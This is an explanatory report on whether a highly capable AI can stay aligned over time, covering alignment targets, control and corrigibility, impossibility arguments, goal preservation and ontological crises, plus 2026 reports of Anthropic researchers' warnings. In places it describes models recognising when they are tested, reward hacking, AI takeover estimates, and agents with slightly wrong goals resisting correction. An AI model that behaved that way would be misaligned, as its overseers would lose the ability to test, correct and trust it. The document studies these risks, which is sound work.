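# Can a highly capable AI stay aligned with human values in the long run?

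## What it means for an AI to stay aligned

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of the work concerns how to train current and near-future systems to follow instructions, tell the truth and do no harm. An older and smaller part of the field concerns whether alignment can last. Some researchers and philosophers hold that people cannot keep an AI far more capable than themselves aligned with human values indefinitely, however well aligned it is at first. Others regard this as a hard engineering problem that no law of nature makes unsolvable. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "aligned" and "impossible" each have several meanings in this debate.

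### Aligned with what?

Alignment here means the state in which an AI's aims and conduct accord with a stated human target. Until someone names the target, the definition is empty. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, set out six candidates:

- Instructions: the AI does what a person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the person meant.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
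- Informed preferences: it does what they would want if they were rational and well informed.
- Interests: it does what is best for them, objectively speaking.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, found problems with every candidate for what an AI should be aligned with. Following instructions literally can produce results people didn't want, as when King Midas turned everything he touched to gold, or when an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled for points and never finished the race. Intentions can be foolish or cruel, and an AI that works much faster than people will face choices nobody has formed an intention about. People's behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for them, since they have addictions, wish each other ill, and learn to want less when they have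 had little. Many different sets of preferences would also explain the same behaviour equally well. Even well-informed people can want to harm others. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to do it. Aligning an AI with values requires someone to decide whose values to use.

His own answer was to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to work with, and defines them more narrowly as the criteria a person uses in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. In practice, developers still rely heavily on what users choose or click, although *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that such preferences are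 not enough.

Whether an AI stays aligned in the long run depends partly on the choice of target. Divergence is a growing difference between what an AI aims at and its target, so an AI can diverge from one target while staying aligned with another. For example, an AI that refuses to help its owner gamble away his savings departs from his instructions but serves his interests. The targets also change at different speeds. Instructions change by the minute, and the need for food and shelter hardly changes at all. People's values change at a speed somewhere in between, which is a difficulty of its own. An argument that no AI can stay aligned with one target may therefore not apply to another.

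### Alignment and control

Control is the other way to keep people safe from an AI. It covers anything that restrains the system regardless of its aims, such as isolated computers, limited permissions, monitoring and an off switch. Most banks combine the two approaches by hiring clerks they believe are honest, then locking the till and counting the money every night in case they are wrong. Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct, retrain or shut it down, belongs to both approaches. It is part of alignment because it concerns the AI's aims, but its purpose is to keep control working.

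Concern about alignment began with the question of what happens when people can no longer control a machine. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960, in a passage that Gabriel quotes, that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. If people can stop and adjust the machine, a wrong purpose is only a nuisance. Five years later, the British statistician I. J. Good extended the problem to machines that design their successors, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need make,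 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not say what would keep its successors docile.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, distinguishes containing a system from aligning it, by which he means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, he writes, people will have to do both "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He adds that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how. He leaves open whether this can be done, and proposes building systems with limited autonomy for particular fields, such as medicine, which he expects to pose a milder version of the problem.

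### Becoming aligned and staying aligned

In this report, a highly capable AI is one that outperforms the people overseeing it at most intellectual work, so that they cannot check all its reasoning directly. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which Suleyman defines as performing far better than humans at all tasks. Whether an AI meets this bar also depends on its overseers, so the same AI may be highly capable relative to one team but not to another with better tools. Long-run alignment is alignment that persists, with no end date, as the AI learns and changes its own program, as later systems replace it, and as the world around it changes.

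An AI system can become aligned and later stop being aligned. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations, on Twitter. Microsoft had tested it with groups of users and was satisfied with how it talked. Within a day Tay was posting racist abuse, much of it deliberately supplied by Twitter users, and Microsoft took it down. Tay's conduct no longer matched its developers' intentions, though those intentions had not changed. The example is crude, because Tay had no real aims and some of its worst posts simply repeated what users told it to repeat. One could also say that Microsoft had shown only that Tay behaved well with well-meaning users, not that it was well behaved in general. The same ambiguity arises with more serious systems. An AI that goes wrong late may have lost its alignment or may never have had it, and the two problems need different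 fixes.

A favourable judgement of today's models therefore tells us little about later ones. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under his username, evhub (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said that he remained very worried about alignment in the future.

To see what "no end date" demands, suppose that each new generation of an AI carries the same chance *p* of a failure that nobody repairs, independently of earlier generations. The chance that alignment survives *n* generations is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that is about 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500, and for any fixed *p* above zero it tends to zero as *n* grows. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the risks of all generations add up to only 2%,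 and alignment survives forever with a probability of about 98%. Permanence is therefore not an absurd thing to ask for, but it requires the risk to shrink fast enough for the total to stay small. Anyone who thinks that divergence is inevitable needs to explain why the risk would not shrink that fast.

(Only failures that nobody repairs count in this sum. An AI that slips and gets corrected has stayed aligned in the sense that matters here, so long as someone is still able and willing to do the correcting.)

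### Four claims that alignment is impossible

People who say that alignment is impossible may mean any of four things:

1. No aligned, highly capable AI can exist.
2. One can exist, but nobody can recognise it.
3. People can build one and recognise it, but its alignment will not last.
4. Its alignment could last, but people will not manage it.

Each grants what the one above it denies, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for its neighbours.

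To show that no aligned system can exist, someone would need to state the target precisely and prove that no possible program meets it. Failed attempts at alignment do not amount to such a proof, and a single working example would refute the claim. The most likely way to prove it is to find a contradiction in the target. If an AI must satisfy everybody's preferences and two people want incompatible things, then no AI can qualify, and neither can any person or government. Choosing a consistent target avoids this problem, which is roughly the purpose of Gabriel's search for fair principles. The claim also has to be about highly capable systems that do useful work, because a program that does nothing complies with any list of prohibitions.

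Whether anyone could recognise an aligned AI is partly a mathematical question. There are proofs that no general procedure can sort every program correctly by how it will behave, but they do not rule out checking one particular program, especially one designed to be checkable. The rest is the empirical question of whether good behaviour under test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. People inferring an AI's aims from its behaviour face the same difficulty as an AI inferring human preferences, since many different aims would lead an AI to behave well while people are watching. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports an interview in which Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, gave one reason for concern. He said that models that recognise when someone is testing them have become a routine part of the work. That weakens ordinary tests, but better ones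 may still be possible, such as tests that examine a model's internal workings.

Most defenders of inevitable divergence allow that an AI may start out aligned, so they need to show that its alignment will not last. That means identifying something that pushes the AI's aims away from the target and explaining why repair would not keep up. Pressure alone proves little, since bodies and buildings decay constantly and people maintain them. A proof would have to start from a model of how AI systems change, and would be only as reliable as that model. Direct evidence would be a record of highly capable systems over many rounds of retraining and replacement. No such record exists yet, so the argument relies on theory, evidence from weaker systems, and analogies with people, animals and institutions.

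No theorem could prove the claim that people will not manage to keep a highly capable AI aligned. The evidence would have to be about people: how much time and money they spend on the problem, what competition pushes them to do, and whether they stop when they see warning signs. This is also the only one of the four claims that people can make false by deciding to act differently.

Keeping an AI aligned normally involves noticing when it becomes misaligned, so it depends partly on being able to recognise alignment. If nobody can recognise alignment, nobody can maintain it on purpose, and an AI that stayed aligned anyway would have done so by luck, as far as its overseers could tell.

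### The dispute in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a statement that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on its way to having one. His colleague Samuel Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

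Axios notes that critics suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. That suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, since he told Axios that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Hubinger's figure is only a personal estimate. He also limited its scope, saying that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

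Almost everything the two men said falls under the fourth claim. Researchers had no plan as of September 2026, but that would be equally true of a problem that someone will solve in 2030. Coxon's complaint was about the race between companies. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners later. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and he proposed a temporary ban on making models more capable, which suggests he thought more time could help. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible, reasons similarly. In the summary that introduces Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they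 will do better.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in filing to sell shares to the public, warned that models that help build their successors could copy flaws into them, and that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Companies routinely include remote possibilities in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence that this is likely. But it does describe a way alignment could fail to last, and repairs might not keep up because new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

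## Unpredictable actions and unpredictable values

One argument that alignment cannot last is that people cannot know what an AI more capable than themselves will want, because they cannot foresee everything it will do. Hardly anyone disputes that such an AI's actions will be partly unpredictable, but people often know what someone wants without knowing what they will do next. If the inference from unpredictable actions to unpredictable values is sound, alignment fails for any AI clever enough to surprise its overseers. *Beyond Alignment*, an online essay, makes this inference in its opening lines, saying that AI's adaptability and unpredictability make it "nearly impossible" to give a system a fixed set of human values. The essay instead recommends stress tests, monitoring and rules about outcomes, much like the ways societies cope with unpredictable people.

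### The chess master's next move

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author can't invent the thoughts of a character who thinks better than the author does.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers played much worse, so they could not have predicted its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led to it.

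In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects who he expects to win, but not which move he expects next.

Arbital uses an imaginary program, RandomBlue, to argue that this kind of unpredictability differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose a weak player writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which is best, he gives each 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player's forecasts for the two programs are therefore identical on every turn, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue. A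 surprising move from Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason he missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This reasoning depends on knowing the AI's aim. If Deep Blue had been trying to lose, its skill would have made a loss just as predictable. Its programmers knew its aim because they had written it into the program, whereas a modern language model's aims come from training, and developers infer them from its behaviour. The chess example therefore gives no reason to trust an AI's aims, though it does show that being unable to predict its moves is no reason to doubt them.

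Unpredictable actions do make an AI harder to supervise. Supervisors usually notice trouble because somebody does something unexpected. When a highly capable AI does something unexpected, it may have had a better idea than its supervisors, or its aims may have begun to diverge from theirs, and they can't tell which from their surprise alone.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's idea into an impossibility result. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

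1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

"Accurately predict" has to mean predicting all of the system's decisions, since someone could predict a few of them without being as intelligent as the system. Even a weak chess player can often see that a master is about to take an undefended queen. The proof therefore shows that some decisions will be unpredictable, but not which ones.

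Step 3 also has a gap. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and a fast computer could predict its moves by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by restricting the claim to prediction without machine aid. The restricted conclusion, that unaided people cannot foresee every decision of a superintelligence, is plausible and fairly modest.

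Yampolskiy's unpredictability proof is about a system's actions rather than its values, because its definition of unpredictability takes the system's goals as known. He points out that the developers of superhuman game-playing programs could predict that their programs would try to win. He also accepts that people can predict a superintelligence's actions better than chance, and he repeats both the proof and this concession in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

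He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", because most ways to reach a desirable state of the world are unsafe or have harmful side effects, and people can't check in advance which way the AI will take. That is a real danger if the AI's goal leaves out things people care about. But people can know that an AI is safe if they know that it will do nothing harmful, and this may be possible without knowing what it will do. For example, people knew that Deep Blue's moves would be legal even though they couldn't foresee them, because the program considered only legal moves.

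The proof does not depend on time either, so a superintelligence would be as unpredictable on its first day as a century later. Its unpredictability is therefore not evidence that its aims are changing. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. If that is right, a widening capability gap would make divergence harder to notice, but that does not mean the gap would cause it.

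### Computational irreducibility

The legality of a chess move is a simple property. Physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has given a more general reason to doubt that people can guarantee anything important about a powerful system.

Some processes can be predicted without working through every step. To find where a clock's hour hand will be in a million hours, one can divide a million by twelve and move the hand forward by the remainder. Other processes seem to have no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. Even very simple programs can be like this. A row of black and white cells, each changing colour according to a fixed rule about its neighbours, can produce patterns for which nobody has found a formula.

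He explains this with what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do computations as sophisticated as any other's. If it is right, brains and computers have no general advantage over the systems they try to predict, so they cannot skip steps to find the outcome sooner.

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applied this to AI. Suppose people write rules to ensure that an AI never does anything bad. If the computations of the AI or of the world around it are irreducible, nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules, so a surprise is always possible. Wolfram argues that the only systematic remedy is to make the system reducible, but then it "can't make use of the full power of computation". He adds that nobody can prove that human leaders won't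 do anything crazy either, and that they quite often have.

He did not think ChatGPT did much irreducible computation in 2023, since data passed through its network only once for each piece of text it produced. He accepted that feeding the text back in might, in principle, allow any computation. Models that reason at length before answering feed a great deal of text back in, so his argument applies more strongly to them.

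But Wolfram writes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning features that people can predict even though they can't predict the whole system. One cell in the row might always be black, for example. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one describes only their large-scale behaviour and ignores the details. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a paper in the philosophy of science, likewise argues that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut for predicting everything about a system, which leaves open whether an AI's good behaviour could be one of the predictable features. Wolfram says that no realistic definition of "crazy" would allow a proof that an AI will never do anything crazy, but his only argument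 for this is irreducibility itself.

### Counting billiard balls

*Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) describes a computer made of billiard balls. Identical balls travel across a grid at the same speed, without friction, and bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors. A ball at a given place and moment stands for 1, and the absence of a ball for 0. Each point where two paths cross acts as a logic gate. If two balls arrive together, they collide and leave along deflected paths; if only one arrives, it carries straight on. A ball on a deflected path therefore shows that both balls arrived, while a ball on a straight path shows that it arrived alone. Mirrors direct the balls from one crossing to the next. With suitable mirrors and starting positions, the machine can carry out any computation that someone specifies.

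If Wolfram is right, there is in general no shortcut to finding out where the balls will be after a billion steps. But we can predict how many there will be without knowing what the machine is computing. Every collision sends out as many balls as came in, and balls don't appear or disappear between collisions, so the number never changes.

This design requires extra balls as inputs and produces unneeded outputs. When Fredkin and Toffoli converted an ordinary adding circuit piece by piece, the result ran five times slower. But the machine can still compute anything an ordinary computer can. A system can therefore be capable of any computation and still have a property that people can guarantee forever.

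Comparing "cares about people" to the number of balls is of limited use. The machine keeps the same number of balls whatever program it runs, so counting them doesn't show whether the program is harmful. A useful guarantee has to exclude something. Engineers can sometimes exclude an action without restricting the computation behind it. The controller of a hospital infusion pump could run any program to choose a dose, as long as a separate limiter blocked every dose above a fixed maximum. That works because the maximum is a number and the limiter sits between the controller and the patient. Nobody knows how to write "cares about people" as a number, or as a condition on the weights of a neural network.

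If an AI "cares" about people only when nobody comes to harm, then whether it cares depends on the world as well as on the AI. Nothing in the world guarantees human welfare, just as a doctor's good intentions don't guarantee that patients survive. But if "cares" means that the AI chooses between options according to how it expects them to affect people, caring is a property of the AI alone, as trying to win was a property of Deep Blue. Deep Blue kept that property from game to game because none of its moves changed the part of the program that rated positions.

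Computing power does not rule out an AI having a lasting aim, and neither does Rice's theorem, which concerns classifying arbitrary programs by their behaviour. But to guarantee a lasting aim, developers would have to state it exactly and show that every change to the AI preserves it. Current training does neither. Any aims a model has are stored in its weights, which the next round of training changes, and a model that reflects on its goals might also revise them.

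People also rely on many things they can't prove. Someone may be confident that a friend will be kind without being able to predict what she will say. Caring about people could be a similar regularity in an AI, visible in its behaviour as a whole. That would justify confidence for a while, but not a permanent guarantee, and the evidence would have to come from watching how the AI behaves, especially when it fails.

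### Whether models fail in a consistent direction

People can predict an AI's goals only if those goals are fairly stable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stable goals in the mistakes of language models. A model pursuing a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, whereas the mistakes of a "hot mess" would vary and serve no goal.

They used a standard result in statistics, which splits average error into two parts:

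error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

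They asked the same model each question many times, usually at least 30, and adapted this formula to each task. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

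On every task, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. When the researchers split a model's answers to the same question into a longer half and a shorter half, the longer answers were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

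Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

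Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If that holds for much more capable systems, they are less likely to diverge from human values by competently pursuing something else. One reason for caution is that the models studied all date from 2025 and far more capable ones have since appeared, but there are several others.

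Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 8 to 2 between a small model and a large one, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

Inconsistent answers also don't imply inconsistent aims. A student who guesses at the hard exam questions may still be single-minded about passing, and a chess master who always aims to win plays different moves in different games. This matters most for the open-ended questions about AI risk. These have no agreed right answer against which to measure bias, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied.

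They also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. If the objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink. They therefore want more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success.

Random errors are easier to remove than consistent ones, at least when a model can try again. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias didn't change. An AI acting in the world often has only one attempt, and then its random errors tend to accumulate unless something corrects them.

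Random changes to an AI's aims could accumulate in the same way. If each of *n* updates shifts an aim by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared distance from the starting point is *n*σ², which grows without limit as updates continue. Without correction, an AI could therefore drift away from its target without having a coherent wrong goal. It would drift more slowly than an AI with such a goal, because the typical distance grows as the square root of *n* rather than as *n*. The experiments don't show whether aims drift this way, since each model stayed fixed while the researchers tested it.

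## Whether greater intelligence changes an agent's values

An AI's aims might drift at random, but an AI might also change its aims because it has learned more and thought harder, as people often do between the ages of twenty and fifty. If greater intelligence in itself moves an agent away from its original values, giving an AI good values is of little lasting use, because every improvement in the AI would weaken them. The best-known position in the field is that intelligence has no such effect.

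### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this position the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. He pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One example is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. More of that skill would make the AI better at counting without giving it a reason to stop.

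He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goals could exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physical machines.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can accompany almost any level of intelligence. People usually cite it as a warning that a brilliant AI could have terrible goals, but it also implies that a superintelligent AI could care about people. Anyone who thinks this concern must fade therefore has to name a cause other than intelligence.

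The thesis is only about which agents can exist, though, not what happens to a particular agent as it learns. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, notes that his replies to critics rely on the possibility of an AI whose final goals are stable and override everything else. Bostrom supposes that people could program such an AI, but this doesn't show that they will.

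### Gandhi and the pill

*Preference stability* uses a thought experiment to explain why an agent would try to keep the goals it has. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he expects that he would kill if he took the pill, so he refuses it. He would be quite content with his new desires after taking it, but he makes the decision based on the desires he has now.

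The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that almost any advanced AI would reason like this. An agent chooses actions by their expected results, which it judges by its present goals. Changing its goals is one such action, and the results include everything the agent does afterwards. With different goals, it would probably do less to achieve its present ones, so it has a reason not to change them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and takes a suggestion from a malicious arsonist. If the agent ends up with the goal of burning books, books will be worse off than if nobody had built it.

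An agent's motive to preserve its final goals has limits. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and both he and Bostrom list cases in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt a desire for revenge and let its enemies know, to deter attacks. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, so that others will make deals with it. It might delete part of a goal that takes a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Bostrom adds that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate, and that people often choose to have a child while expecting to care about the child in a way they don't yet. In all these cases the change serves the agent's present goals, so the cases are not evidence that intelligence undermines goals.

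How strong the motive would be is harder to say. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes a similar point about power: that power is useful for most goals doesn't tell us how much of it an agent will seek, or what it will give up to get it. An agent with a reason to protect its goals may likewise have stronger reasons to do something else. It also has to know what a change would do. *Preference stability* concedes that less advanced agents may not understand which changes to themselves would preserve their goals, and Gandhi would be in trouble if the pill came without a label. (Whether engineers can supply the means of preserving goals is a separate matter.)

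Whether goal preservation helps or harms long-run alignment depends on when it starts. An AI that already has the right goals would help keep them, but one with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a version of this problem in an agent whose utility function, which assigns numerical scores to outcomes, is meant to change as its picture of the world becomes more accurate. If the agent judges every action by its current utility function, it may act to stop those changes. The proposed solution is an agent that learns to model how it will calculate values, including future updates, and uses that model to choose its actions.

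### When the goal no longer fits the world

Gandhi's reasoning assumes that he knows what he wants and can tell whether the world contains it. An agent that learns enough may lose the second ability. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its goal now refers to things that its new model of the world may not contain, so the agent has to decide what the goal means before it can keep it.

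He worked through a much smaller case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. To carry its goal over, de Blanc looked for a translation between the two models that would let each of them predict, as closely as possible, the same movements and the same sights as the other. A program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs matched each new square to one or two old ones. The new value of a square *s* is then the average of the old values, weighted by how strongly *s* matches each old square *o*:

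U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

The table shows the result for the agent's actual goal and, for comparison, for the goal of standing on the second square from the left.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
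| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right-hand end stays the same. The other goal becomes less precise, because the agent now gives half credit to a square it previously had no preference about. This goal had to change slightly because the agent learned something true, even though nothing tampered with the agent and it made no mistake.

De Blanc stresses that his method is a first attempt. It covers only models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's senses and movements to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Defining the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, since the possible perceptions don't change when the agent's model does. De Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands in for what people want, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to do what they want. *Model-based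 Utility Functions* (2011) proposes describing the wanted objects in a way that the agent can match to whatever it finds in the model it learns, which works as long as something in the new model fits the description.

People have been through changes like this without much harm. They still wanted warm houses after physicists stopped believing that heat was a fluid, because the new theory still had a place for warmth. A goal is at risk when the new theory contains nothing that matches what the goal refers to, or contains several things that do. If an AI came to think of a person as a pattern that can run in several places at once, the instruction "don't let anyone die" could mean several things, and it wouldn't specify which. People would have the same difficulty, and the AI's values would begin to diverge from theirs if the AI chose a different meaning.

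### Conflicting values, and goals mixed with beliefs

An agent may also find that its values are inconsistent. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He could drive in circles forever, because he always prefers another city to the one he is in. Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to remove such inconsistencies, which waste resources and which rivals can exploit.

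The traveller can stop driving in circles by dropping any one of his three preferences, since the other two give a consistent ranking. But which city comes first depends on which preference he drops. His old values don't tell him which one to drop, so there is no single set of values for him to preserve. An AI trained to be both honest and kind faces a similar conflict when the truth would hurt someone. As it thinks the conflict through, it may settle on a rule that its trainers would reject, even though it has gained no new value.

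Bostrom is less sure that agents would bother to resolve their inconsistencies. Writing about beliefs rather than desires, he points out that an agent loses little by having inconsistent ones if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and it saves the effort of fixing them. People have many inconsistent beliefs and desires. Svarc speculates that more capable agents may have more varied goals, which could include deferring to people. More goals would mean more conflicts to settle, though an AI that wanted to defer to people could at least ask them how to settle those conflicts.

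An agent's goals and beliefs may not be separate. In the textbook agent, one component predicts outcomes and another scores them, as Deep Blue's evaluation function scored chess positions. Such an agent can learn new facts without changing how it scores outcomes. Training a neural network does not set aside some weights for beliefs and others for goals, so learning that changes its beliefs may also change its goals. The two are hard to separate in people as well. When a farmer becomes convinced that pigs grieve and gives up pork, it is hard to say whether he applied an old value to a new fact or acquired a new value. *Position Paper* (2025) describes advanced agents in similar terms, saying that their behaviour emerges as their perceptual, cognitive and motivational states interact with a world that the agents are themselves changing.

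This weakens the argument from Gandhi more than the exceptions do. Gandhi can refuse the pill because taking it is a separate act with a known effect, but a mind whose values shift a little with everything it learns has no such act to refuse. It could keep its values fixed only by giving up learning, which would make it worse at achieving them. Nobody can work out from the definition of intelligence how large the shifts would be or whether they would add up in one direction.

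### Dolgikh's argument

Serge Dolgikh, an information technology researcher at the National Aviation University in Kyiv, thinks the shifts would have no limit. *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), his preprint on alignment, concludes that systems able to reach general intelligence will at some stage "form their own views, intents and objectives". He had laid out much of the reasoning in a companion paper, *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024). It runs roughly as follows:

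1. A generally intelligent system succeeds across the whole range of situations it may meet, including those its designers didn't foresee.
2. Nobody can fully describe a complex environment in advance, so the system has to explore, trying out changes to itself and keeping those that work.
3. Outside restrictions on these changes can make the system less successful, so the most successful systems evolve freely.
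4. Forming an intention is an effective way to plan complicated actions. Freely evolving systems will therefore form intentions, and revise them as they revise everything else.
5. The system must also be free to reinterpret its "imperative", the overall purpose by which it decides which changes count as improvements.
6. Its purposes can therefore move away from human ones without any obvious limit, and because it changes faster than people do, the distance grows.

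The third step rests on an inequality:

max Ω over *V* ≥ max Ω over *V*_R

Here Ω measures success, *V* is the set of all changes the system could make, and *V*_R is the smaller set left after restrictions. The inequality is true, just as the best restaurant in a city is at least as good as the best one on a given street. But the two sides can be equal, so a restriction that excludes only bad options does not reduce the success the system can achieve. And if Ω already counts harm to people as failure, avoiding harm is part of success, not a restriction on it.

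The inequality also uses the same standard, Ω, to compare having more options with having fewer, so it gives the system no reason to change Ω. A system that rewrote Ω might well do worse by the original, which is why Gandhi refuses the pill. Dolgikh's case for freedom therefore supports free choice of means, and extending it to the purpose itself depends entirely on his fifth step.

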